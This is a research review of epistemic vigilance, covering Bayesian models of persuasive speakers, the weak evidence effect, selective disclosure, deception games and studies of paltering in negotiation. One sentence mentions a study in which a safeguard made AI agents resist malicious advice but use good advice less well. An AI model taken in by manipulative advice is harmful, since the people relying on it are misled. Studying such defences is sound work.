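In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, so if honest error were the only risk, it might make sense to trust everyone blindly. But speakers want to produce some effect on their audience, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better than the truth. Without protection, listening to others could do people more harm than good.

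A reliable informant must have true information (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints then, but she has a reason to mislead you. The shampoo's owner can likewise doubt whether the housemate knows how much he used, or whether he would have admitted to using it all.

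A listener can trust a speaker and still be vigilant, as long as the trust isn't blind. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People don't expect others to bump into them, but they watch where everyone is going, and watch more closely if someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

Some psychologists think that people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to these participants what a Monishna was. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father",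 and found no automatic acceptance. People may check mainly what matters to them, and the shampoo's owner does care whether the bottle is empty.

A lawyer could understand Bronston's answer as a denial without believing it. Sperber and colleagues find that people in everyday conversation also separate understanding a claim from accepting it. Suppose Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to a party, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy thinks Joan is badly paid. If he chose the interpretation he found easiest to believe, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has at least some money, which is true of nearly everyone. Instead, he takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, and then decides whether to believe it.

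The two processes may not be fully independent. In *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* (Dolan, 2026), listeners were more likely to pick up what a politician implied if they shared the politician's party. If distrust explains this difference, it can stop some listeners from drawing an implicature at all.

### A vigilant owner

The shampoo example shows how much a known risk of manipulation should weaken an implicature. Suppose a share $m$ of housemates is manipulative and always says "some", while the rest are cooperative with $\alpha = 1$. If there is shampoo left, every housemate says "some". If the bottle is empty, the manipulative ones still say it and the cooperative ones say it a third of the time, so the probability of hearing "some" is

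$$m + \frac{1-m}{3} = \frac{1+2m}{3}.$$

An owner who knows $m$ and starts at even odds should therefore believe that there is shampoo left with probability

$$P(\text{part used} \mid \text{“some”}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1+2m}{3}} = \frac{3}{4+2m}.$$

| Share of manipulative housemates, $m$ | Vigilant owner's belief in "part used" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

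An owner who is sure that the housemate is manipulative but says only true things ends up with the same 0.5 as the literal listener. When the owner is unsure of the housemate's motives, the vigilant owner does better than both the literal and the pragmatic listener. For example, when 38 per cent of housemates are manipulative, the vigilant owner's average log loss is 0.52, compared with about 0.55 for each of the other two. No other way of forming beliefs from the same information has a lower average loss.

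The owner can also learn about a particular housemate. Suppose the owner starts at $m = 0.5$, hears "some" and then finds the bottle empty. A manipulative housemate would certainly have said "some", and a cooperative one would have said it one time in three, so the probability that this one is manipulative rises to 0.75. The next time he says "some", the owner's belief that there is shampoo left should be 0.55 instead of 0.60. If he had said "all", the owner would have known he was cooperative, because in this example a manipulative housemate never says it.

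The same formula works for doubts about the speaker's competence. A housemate who never noticed how much was left would also say "some" in both cases, so $m$ could also be the share of housemates who don't know.

Doubt about the housemate's motives and doubt about his knowledge have different effects if he could have said something stronger. Suppose he could also say "I left you some", which is true only if there is shampoo left. A manipulative housemate who had left some would say so, because that would remove all doubt. If he says only "I used some of your shampoo", an owner who is sure he is manipulative can infer that the bottle is empty. A housemate who doesn't know whether any is left couldn't have made the stronger statement, so the owner is left at even odds on whether the bottle is empty. A listener who suspects the speaker's motives can therefore be right to be more sceptical than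 a literal listener.

### When weak evidence backfires

Psychologists have found the same pattern in how people react to arguments, and call it the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may come to think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. The teacher in Grice's example produces a similar effect on purpose when he recommends a philosophy student by praising only his English and attendance.

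Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it by adding a persuasive goal to the speaker in the RSA model. Let $s$ be the true state, as before, and $s^*$ the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in. The speaker's reward for an utterance $u$ is

$$U(u; s, s^*) = \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \beta \log P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u),$$

and the speaker chooses $u$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$. The first term is the helpful speaker's reward from the original model, which rules out false statements. The second term is the persuasive goal, and $\beta$ is its weight. When $\beta$ is 0, the speaker is the original cooperative one. The listener then works backwards as usual, but from this speaker:

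$$P_{L}(s \mid u, s^*, \beta) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S}(u \mid s, s^*, \beta).$$

Barnett and colleagues tested the model with a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant earns money if the judge decides "longer" and the other if the judge decides "shorter", and the judge knows this. The contestants can't lie, since they have to show a real stick, but they can choose which one.

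Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. A literal judge treats it as a random stick that happens to be longer than 5 inches. A judge who expects to see the longest stick infers that the other four are shorter than 6 inches. If all lengths are equally likely to begin with, the two judges should expect these averages:

| Stick shown | Literal judge's expected average | Expected average if the contestant shows the longest stick |
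|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 inches | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 5.8 |

If the contestant is strongly biased, a stick of 6 or 7 inches should therefore count as evidence against "longer", even though the stick itself is longer than 5 inches.

The researchers analysed responses from 723 participants. The participants first saw sample sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and, thinking from the contestants' perspective, said which one each contestant would show first. Then they acted as judges and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The weakest evidence was a stick one inch from the midpoint in the direction the contestant wanted.

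Weak evidence backfired among the 67 per cent of participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7. Among the other 33 per cent it was 50.1, so the weak evidence hardly changed their belief. An earlier version of the experiment with 708 participants gave similar results.

The rival explanation is that people count evidence against a claim if it falls below some minimum strength. Barnett and colleagues found that their model predicted judgements best when it treated participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick as pragmatic and most of the others as literal. But its lead over the rival was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The difference between the two groups is better evidence for the pragmatic account, because the rival does not explain why participants' expectations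 about contestants would predict their judgements.

But Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations without trying to change them, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. They looked for differences in attention and found none. Playing the contestant first may also have prompted participants to think about motives. Because contestants chose sticks instead of words, the experiment tests inference from a speaker's choice, which implicature depends on, but not implicature itself.

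### Selective truths

When a speaker uses words, it is harder to tell what else they could have said. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. They used a Bayesian model to compare a credulous listener, who assumes that speakers are trying to inform, with a vigilant one, who allows for bias.

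The credulous listener learned quickly from cooperative speakers but was very easy to persuade. The vigilant listener recovered the truth more accurately, even when speakers cared only about persuading. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. An investigator who wanted the drug to look good would have reported that most patients improved if that were true, so saying "some" suggests that most did not.

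The shampoo example shows why the vigilant listener took longer to reach a conclusion. Suppose several people independently tell the owner about the same bottle, and all say "some". If the owner trusts them, each report triples the odds that there is shampoo left, so two reports give 90 per cent confidence. If the owner thinks half of them are manipulative, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and reaching the same confidence takes six reports. These results come from a model, so they show what vigilance can achieve, not how vigilant people are.

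### Benevolence and incentives

Listeners usually have to judge motives from what they know about the speaker. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, separate how much the speaker cares about the listener from what the speaker stands to gain. If the listener takes an action $a$, such as signing up for a credit card, the listener gets $R_L(a)$ and the speaker gets $R_S(a)$. The speaker values the action at

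$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker tends to choose the advice with the best expected result by this measure, assuming that the listener will take it at face value:

$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)\Big).$$

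Here $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)$ is the probability that a naive listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$. The vigilant listener infers $R_L$ from the advice, using their beliefs about $R_S$ and $\lambda$.

As a simplified example, suppose that a new credit card is worth 1 to the listener if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and that a plainer card is worth 0.5. An adviser earns a bonus $b$, in the same units, if the listener takes the new card. An adviser who always chooses the better option by the joint measure will recommend a bad card when

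$$(1-\lambda)\,b > 0.5\,\lambda.$$

If the bonus is 0.1, only advisers with a benevolence below one sixth will recommend a bad card. If it is 1, everyone below two thirds will. A listener who puts the adviser's benevolence at 0.5 can therefore rely on the recommendation when the bonus is 0.1. When the bonus is 1, the listener learns nothing about the card from the recommendation, because this adviser would recommend it whether it was good or bad.

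Oktar and colleagues first tried this with 77 participants, who imagined that a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a card in return for a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation more when they thought the adviser cared about them. When the adviser was a stranger, participants' opinion of the card could fall below neutral, so they took the recommendation as a sign that the card was bad.

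*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes two larger experiments. In the first, 626 participants judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. Each participant rated 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, and also rated how benevolent each adviser was and how attractive each incentive was. Larger incentives lowered trust, but less so when the adviser seemed benevolent. The model's average predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with participants' average answers at 0.94 or more in all three settings. The average correlation for individual participants was 0.60.

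But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, did about as well. It explained 31.9 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 31.7 per cent for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how the effect of a bigger incentive shrank as benevolence grew.

The second experiment, with 555 participants, tested the two explanations against each other by giving speakers and listeners a common interest. For example, the adviser now split the referral bonus equally with the person who signed up. The simple rule predicts that a larger bonus will still reduce trust, whereas the Bayesian model predicts that it will increase trust because the listener now benefits too. Participants did trust advisers more when the incentives were larger. The Bayesian model's average predictions again correlated with their answers at 0.96, while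 the simple rule's predictions tended to be in the wrong direction.

A rule that added incentives to benevolence would have worked in the second experiment, but no single rule of this kind fits both experiments. People might switch between rules, but they would have to notice when interests are shared. Participants had a lot of help with this. They read an explanation, answered a question about whether the adviser's reward would benefit them and received feedback, and the researchers excluded 83 people who still had not understood. The results therefore show that people can use information about shared interests once they have it. They also concern trust in explicit recommendations, not implicatures, and nobody was really trying to mislead the participants.

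### When silence gives the speaker away

Economists have a theoretical argument that wary listeners can make hiding information pointless. Suppose every restaurant has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common. A restaurant can show its certificate or withhold it, but it can't forge one. Customers prefer restaurants they think are cleaner.

1. If customers think nothing of silence, they expect an average grade of 3 from a restaurant that shows no certificate. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs.
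2. Customers realise this, so they expect silent restaurants to have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Restaurants with a 3 now gain by showing their certificates.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only restaurants with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosure, and customers know what their silence means.

Economists call this process unravelling. It only requires customers to ask why a restaurant would keep quiet, and nobody has to punish restaurants for doing so. If the dirtiest restaurant in town keeps quiet, a literal customer, who takes silence as no information, would expect a 3, while a fully sceptical customer would correctly expect a 1.

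The argument works only if customers know that the restaurant has a certificate and could show it at no cost. They also have to follow the reasoning to the end, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many people don't. In their laboratory game, senders disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders exploited this weakness. On average they predicted receivers' reactions accurately, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

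Outside the laboratory, people may seldom get that kind of feedback. If a restaurant doesn't disclose its poor hygiene grade, a customer who eats there and doesn't fall ill never finds out that the grade was poor.

Selective evidence is harder to allow for when the speaker has a lot to choose from. In the earlier example, sound houses pass 80 per cent of surveys and unsound ones 40 per cent. Suppose a seller has room to show only two surveys. If only two exist and both are good, a buyer who started at even odds should be 80 per cent confident that the house is sound. If the seller chose the two from ten, the buyer should be only 51 per cent confident, because even an unsound house will have at least two good surveys out of ten about 95 per cent of the time. To correct for this, the buyer has to know or guess how many surveys there were, and can't just assume that anything missing is bad.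 *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to measure this effect of selection separately from that of concealment, and the results support the main qualitative predictions of the theory.

### What suspicion costs

A listener who misjudges the speaker's motives can do worse than one who trusts too readily. In the original shampoo example, where the only options are "some" and "all", such mistakes do fairly little harm. The table shows the owner's average log loss for different assumptions about how many housemates are manipulative.

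| Share the owner assumes | Loss if the housemate is cooperative | Loss if the housemate is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pragmatic listener) | 0.375 | 0.837 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.714 |
| 1 (same as literal listener) | 0.462 | 0.693 |

An owner who assumes that half of all housemates are manipulative loses little if the housemate is cooperative, and avoids most of the extra loss that a trusting owner suffers if the housemate is manipulative. Moderate suspicion is therefore a good policy here for an owner who knows nothing about the housemate.

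Mistakes about a speaker's motives do more harm when the speaker could have said something stronger. If an owner is certain that the housemate is manipulative and would have said "I left you some" if he could, the owner will conclude from "I used some" that the bottle is empty. If the housemate was honest and just didn't think to say more, the owner will be certain of something false. In the Stick Contest, a judge who sees a 6-inch stick that an unbiased contestant picked at random should expect an average of 5.2 inches. A literal judge does, but a suspicious judge expects 4.0.

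People often have little evidence when they judge a speaker's motives. Sperber and colleagues point out that matching one's trust to each speaker, topic and situation takes mental effort, so people often rely on general impressions instead. In one experiment they describe, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time. That agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. Listeners are also poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even when they have professional training or the liar is three years old. They can often find out what a speaker stands to gain more easily than they can judge honesty from appearance.

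Even people who know a speaker's intentions may not draw the right conclusions. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked participants to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues. Some clues came from a helpful provider, some from one who chose at random, and some from providers who could mislead but not lie. The researchers report limits in how well people reason about both random and deliberately misleading clues.

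Listeners who guard against selfish speakers may also disregard honest ones. In the model by Oktar and colleagues, a listener who thinks a speaker is purely selfish ignores the speaker's testimony completely, even when it is true. If two political camps each believe this about the other's experts, the same statement will persuade one camp but not the other, even if both reason well from their different starting beliefs. Similarly, a safeguard tested in *Under the Influence* (2026) made AI agents better at resisting malicious advice but worse at using good advice.

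A speaker can also manipulate the listener's estimate of his motives. The vigilant owner takes a single "all" as proof that the housemate is cooperative. A housemate who knows this could admit to drinking all of a cheap bottle and then say "some" about an expensive one. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* analyses a related case, in which a banker takes a client to lunch and contradicts the image of a bank that solves problems and dictates terms. A naive client believes the banker because the remarks seem to go against the bank's interest in looking strong. A strategic client notices that the banker has paid for lunch and damaged the bank's image, and infers that the banker must have a lot to gain from being believed.

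Speakers who expect suspicion may also hold back their best evidence. Barnett and colleagues extend their model to a listener who doesn't know how biased the speaker is and tries to infer this from what the speaker shows. Seeming biased then works against the speaker, who may choose an 8-inch stick over a 9-inch one to look more neutral. This makes little sense in the Stick Contest, where everyone knows what each contestant wants, but some participants who expected weaker sticks may have reasoned this way. A version of the model that allowed for such speakers fitted the answers somewhat better. Where motives are hidden, a listener who learns to recognize this tactic will start to distrust moderate evidence too, including from honest speakers whose evidence really is mixed.

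## Do people mislead by implicature in experiments, and are listeners taken in?

People mislead by implicature in experiments, at least when they know how the listener is likely to react. The most direct evidence comes from *Strategies of Deception*, in which Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019) gave participants much the same choice as the housemate with the empty shampoo bottle, and told them that the listener knew whether they were a partner or an opponent.

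### A card game against a wary listener

In their game, two players, a describer and a guesser, see the same two cards. One card has a green border and the other a red one, but only the describer can see the borders. The guesser has to find the green card. The describer completes the sentence "The green card is the card where ..." with one of three endings. In the cooperative version, the describer earns a bonus when the guesser finds the green card. In the competitive versions, the describer earns it when the guesser picks the red card.

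Suppose all the objects on the green card are keys and some are pink, while all the objects on the red card are pink and some are keys. A describer who wants the guesser to go wrong can describe the green card as the one where "some of the objects are keys." This is true of the green card, but a guesser who takes "some" to mean "not all" will choose the red one. The describer could instead identify the green card by saying that some of its objects are pink, or end the sentence with a word that fits both cards or neither and so doesn't reveal which card is meant.

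Other rounds used numbers ("five of the objects are pumpkins", when the other card has more than five) or implicatures that depend on the layout of the cards. For example, "all of the objects in the top row are blue" suggests that the other objects are not all blue. In the remaining rounds, only endings that were plain statements with "all" picked out a card, so a describer had to say something false to point to the wrong card.

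All 103 participants played the describer. They thought the guesser was another person, but it was a program. They first played 18 practice rounds with feedback to learn how the guesser behaved. Franke and colleagues counted a participant as having learned this if they made the best move at least half the time.

| Guesser | Which card it picks | Describer's best move | Average share of best moves in practice | Participants who learned |
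|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | The one described | Describe the green card | 99% | 39 of 39 |
| Naive opponent | The one described | Describe the red card | 52% | 19 of 33 |
| Strategic opponent | The other one | Describe the green card | 64% | 19 of 31 |

In the 36 rounds that followed, the participants who had learned chose the winning description more often than any other in all three conditions. They used implicatures to point a naive opponent to the wrong card, and they pointed a strategic opponent to the right one, expecting to be disbelieved. They did better against the strategic opponent, even though the reasoning is harder. Franke and colleagues suggest that a double bluff is easy to keep up once a player has worked it out, because the player describes the green card every time. Misleading a naive opponent means resisting that description in every round.

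Participants used number words as reliably as plain statements, which fits the finding that people regard Molly's "I ate three" as a lie. They were generally less consistent with "some" and with implicatures that depended on the layout. After the game, the researchers asked whether the other player would accept sentences such as "Some trouts are fish". Participants who expected the other player to reject most of these sentences were about as reliable with "some" as with plain statements, against both kinds of opponent. But only 25 of the participants who had learned expected this, and they were spread over the three conditions.

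The main results leave out 26 of the 64 participants in the competitive conditions because they didn't learn the guesser's strategy. Their choices in the game showed no clear pattern. Franke and colleagues wanted to know whether people can mislead by implicature when they understand the listener, and the exclusion is reasonable for that question. But it means the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is. Some of the excluded participants may also have understood the game and mixed their answers on purpose, as one reviewer pointed out. That would be a sensible way to play against a human opponent.

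The exclusion also favoured participants who were willing to lie. The practice rounds used only plain statements, so the best move against a naive opponent was to say something false. Someone who was willing to mislead with "some" but would never say "all" falsely would have failed the practice and been excluded from the analysis.

The threshold for learning was also low. A participant who tossed a coin in each practice round to decide which card to describe would pass about 59 per cent of the time, and 58 and 61 per cent of participants passed in the two competitive conditions. Those who passed can't all have been guessing, since their later choices were fairly consistent, but some had probably learned little.

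Participants also completed a sentence they were given, so they didn't have to think of a misleading one themselves. Its wording made the implicature easier to draw, because "the card where" suggests that only one card fits. In an earlier version by Dulcinati, participants had more freedom in how they described the cards. They too used all three kinds of implicature to deceive opponents, but the pattern was less clear.

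### Misleading, lying or giving nothing away

Outside the laboratory, speakers can usually choose whether to mislead, lie or evade the question. In a preliminary study, Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven awkward situations. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The options were the truth, two lies, two uninformative replies and two misleading ones, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker".

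| Type of reply | Share of choices | Share expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 37% | 14% |
| Misleading | 37% | 29% |
| Uninformative | 15% | 29% |
| Lie | 10% | 29% |

The students clearly avoided lies, and those who didn't tell the whole truth usually preferred to mislead. But they were only imagining what they would say, and may have chosen the replies that made them look better.

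A true but misleading statement can also give the listener useful information. In the pirate experiments by Ransom and colleagues, where hints about the treasure had to be true, some misleading hints ruled out one or two of the four maps. The more maps a misleading hint ruled out, the less often participants chose it. Overall, participants most often chose hints that ruled out nothing, although they used misleading hints more when the explorer trusted them.

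Verbrugge and Mol (2008) observed players who had reason to be uninformative in a two-sided version of the game Mastermind. Each player tries to guess the other's secret row of four colours, and both say how close a guess was by choosing from a list of Dutch sentences. If two colours are right, a player can say "some colours are right" or, also truthfully, "a colour is right", which an opponent is likely to take to mean only one.

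Six of the 12 players ended up trying to reveal as little as possible. These six used the sentences mostly literally, which allowed them to say "a colour" when there were two. The other six used them more as cooperative speakers would. Verbrugge and Mol had expected players to become more literal as the game became routine and left them more attention for strategy. Mol, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Reflective Cognition as a Secondary Task*, also treat reflection as a second task that people take on while learning a skill. But only one of the six literal players had started out using the sentences mostly cooperatively, so there is little sign that practice caused the difference. With so few players, the study mainly shows that people differ in how they use words with an opponent.

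When the rules allow lies, people also lie. In *To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011), a learner had to work out the position of a hidden rectangle. An informant who knew the answer could mark points as inside or outside it, truthfully or not. Half of the informants earned points for helping the learner and half for making the learner fail. Learners knew their informant might be either kind.

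Montague and colleagues conclude that deceptive informants mislead more often than they lie, and later researchers have cited the experiment for this, but its figures support the claim only weakly. On average, 41 per cent of the competitive informants' hints were lies, and 31 per cent were true but evasive, marking points well outside the rectangle. Most of their hints were true, but some of these helped the learner, such as points in the rectangle's corners. If only the evasive points count as misleading, lies were more common than misleading hints.

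In this experiment, the learners' error, measured as the total distance between the corners they drew and the true ones, was 39 per cent larger with a competitive informant. Learners could check a hint by searching the same spot, but this used one of their five chances to gather evidence about each rectangle. They checked fewer than a third of the hints with either kind of informant, and 19 of the 52 learners never checked any.

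Learners rated competitive informants as less helpful than cooperative ones, with averages of 9.5 and 16.6 on a scale from 1 to 21. Montague and colleagues take this to mean that learners recognised deception well. But 9.5 is close to 11, which stood for "no opinion", so the average learner was hardly sure that a competitive informant was deceptive.

Evasive truths may have contributed little to learners' errors. Learners who received more lies made larger errors (correlation 0.40), and those who received more points in the corners made smaller ones (−0.63). The correlation between evasive points and errors was weaker (0.23) and not statistically significant. A distant point outside the rectangle gives the learner very little information, but it doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer, whereas "some" suggests "not all".

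### Do distrustful listeners still draw the implicature?

Pryslopska (2013) and Dulcinati (2018) put participants in the listener's place in similar games. As Franke and colleagues describe these studies, participants heard a description and had to choose the card or situation the speaker meant. They were less likely to choose the one that fitted the implicature when the speaker was uncooperative.

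A guesser's choice of card shows what the guesser believes, and only indirectly what the guesser took the speaker to mean. A guesser who understands that "some of the objects are keys" is meant to suggest "not all" may still choose the other card because the speaker is an opponent. That choice therefore doesn't establish that people draw fewer implicatures from speakers they distrust. In Dulcinati's study, participants treated both implicatures and plain assertions from uncooperative speakers as false about half the time, which suggests that they distrusted everything the speaker conveyed.

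To separate meaning from belief, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati asked about each directly in *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*. They gave each of 425 native English speakers one of five short stories. In one, you are about to take an exam at work and can't remember whether you have to answer all the open questions. You ask a colleague who has just taken it, and she says that some of them must be answered. In the cooperative version, everyone gets a bonus if enough employees pass. In the uncooperative version, only one person can pass, so she gains if you fail.

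The participants then answered three questions. The table shows how strongly their answers depended on the version of the story, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). These values were calculated from the reported test results.

| Question | Effect of an uncooperative speaker | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible that all the questions must be answered? | More people said yes | 0.29 |
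| Did she mean that you don't need to answer all of them? | No significant difference | 0.04 |
| Was she trying to mislead you? | More people said yes | 0.40 |

So participants understood the implicature about equally often from either speaker, but were less willing to believe it from the uncooperative one. John reacts the same way to Mary's remark about Gabe's flu. The result also supports the view of Sperber and colleagues that people first work out what a speaker means and then decide whether to accept it. The study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, and other listeners may behave differently, as the research on Trump and Harris suggests.

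The stories also made it easy to be vigilant. They stated the colleague's motive, and the first question raised the possibility that the implicature was false, which may not have occurred to some readers otherwise. Participants had nothing to lose by trusting her, so their answers don't show how many would have skipped a question in a real exam.

People may be less careful when nobody draws attention to the speaker's motives, even when those motives are obvious. In the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Harris studied how people respond to invented commercials that either asserted a claim about a product or only implied it. People often accepted the implied claims as if the commercial had asserted them. Knowing that advertisers want to sell something doesn't help much if a listener forgets which claims the advertiser actually made. The study tested how people understand and remember claims,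 though, and someone who misremembers a commercial may still not buy the product.

### Paltering for money

In January 1998, President Bill Clinton told the journalist Jim Lehrer that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. This was true in the present tense, because the relationship had ended months earlier. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the interview to introduce a series of studies on paltering, mostly in negotiations.

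They first asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how often they misled the other side. Of these, 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 57 per cent who said they let the other side keep a false belief and 21 per cent who said they told outright lies. Paltering was regarded as honest by 32 per cent of the executives, and lying by 5 per cent. These are self-reports, and people may be readier to admit to paltering than to lying.

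One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors say on *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors web page about where the data came from, that she was involved in collecting data only for this survey, and the fourth says he doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

The next study gave 550 online participants a financial reason to deceive. They imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and would receive a $1 bonus if it sold. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of a sale. One group could instead lie and say the car had never had problems, for an 80 per cent chance. The other group could palter by saying that it drove smoothly and had recently started in freezing weather, for a 60 per cent chance.

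In the paltering group, 71 per cent chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55 per cent in the lying group, although lying paid better. Participants rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie. If people who refuse to lie are often willing to palter, experiments that screen out people who won't lie could underestimate how many would mislead by implicature. But nobody chose between a palter and a lie, so the study doesn't show how many would give up money to avoid lying.

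Rogers and colleagues tested how paltering affects listeners by having 80 students play the seller of a piece of land and negotiate face to face with a buyer whom the researchers had trained. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The seller asked whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyer either truthfully said yes, falsely said it was for housing, or paltered, beginning with "we have only ever developed residential property before". Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

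| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who expected commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (out of 7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Buyer's honesty after learning the truth (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The palter, a true but misleading statement, worked almost as well as the lie, and the differences were not statistically significant. Until sellers learned the truth, they trusted the palterers as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

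The buyer's figure was always $60 million, and the final price was the average of that and the seller's figure. At these averages, the palter therefore lowered the price by about $3.6 million and the seller's bonus from about $9.40 to $7.60. This somewhat overstates the sellers' loss, because three sellers who heard the truth asked for more than $60 million, which was too much for a deal.

But the $7.2 million difference in the lowest price is between the misled sellers and sellers who knew the buyer's plans, so some of it may reflect what the sellers already believed. All of them knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm. A seller who took the buyer's remark literally would have learned almost nothing new from it, and might have expected housing anyway. Measuring the effect of the implicature itself would require comparing the misled sellers with others who heard the same remark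 but drew no implicature from it, or who got no answer at all.

In a later study, participants played both roles and negotiated by online chat. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. A fifth of the buyers in the honest group paltered anyway. Among sellers whose buyers were told to palter, 83 per cent wrongly expected a residential development, compared with 38 per cent of the other sellers.

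Among buyers who reached a deal, those in the paltering group earned $1.6 million (16 per cent) more than those in the honest group. But 15 per cent of the negotiations in the paltering group ended without a deal, compared with 2 per cent in the honest group. The average profit across all negotiations, including those that failed, was almost the same in the two groups ($10.6 million and $10.5 million).

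Rogers and colleagues think that negotiators with false information may overlook a possible deal. Some sellers may also have noticed that the buyer was avoiding their question. The link between paltering and failed negotiations is uncertain, however, because only eight of the 98 negotiations failed. When the researchers grouped the pairs by what the buyers had actually said, six of the 48 negotiations with a palterer failed, compared with two of the 28 with an honest buyer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

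### When the listener finds out

Palterers seem to underestimate how harshly listeners will judge them. In the chat study, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7 on average. Once the sellers learned what these buyers had known, they rated the buyers' honesty 2.8. Rogers and colleagues explain that palterers think about whether their statements were true, while listeners think about the false impression.

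People also judge paltering more harshly when it responds to a question. In another study, 255 participants imagined paltering about the engine of a car they were selling. They rated themselves as less ethical if the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems (2.7 out of 7) than if the buyer had assumed that it did (3.4). They also felt more obliged to say something about the engine if asked.

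These studies found little difference between the reputations of palterers and liars, whereas Mazzarella and colleagues found that people punish a speaker less for implying something false than for asserting it. The two results may not conflict. After the face-to-face negotiation, the sellers' trust fell by 1.9 points if the buyer had paltered and 2.2 if the buyer had lied. In an online version with 155 participants, trust was also slightly higher for the palterer (2.5 against 2.2). Neither difference was significant, but both favoured the palterer, as Mazzarella and colleagues would predict, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage. However, participants in the online version were no more willing to negotiate again with the palterer than with the liar.

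The researchers also removed much of the speaker's deniability by telling the listener, in every study, what the speaker had known. In one, about a used car, they added that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts and created the opposite impression. A real buyer who discovers a faulty engine may never learn whether the seller knew about it.

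## Does misleading framing work by the same inference?

A doctor can say that 85 per cent of patients survive a treatment or that 15 per cent die. The two statements are equivalent, but people rate the treatment more highly when they hear the survival rate. Framing means choosing between descriptions of the same facts that lead listeners to different judgements, so a speaker can use it to influence people without saying anything false.

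Many psychologists treat framing effects as errors, because the same facts should lead to the same judgement. Another view is that listeners interpret "85 per cent survive" much as the shampoo's owner interprets "some", by asking why the speaker chose those words.

### Half full or half empty

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information. For this to happen, speakers' choices between the descriptions must vary with some background fact, and listeners must be sensitive to that pattern.

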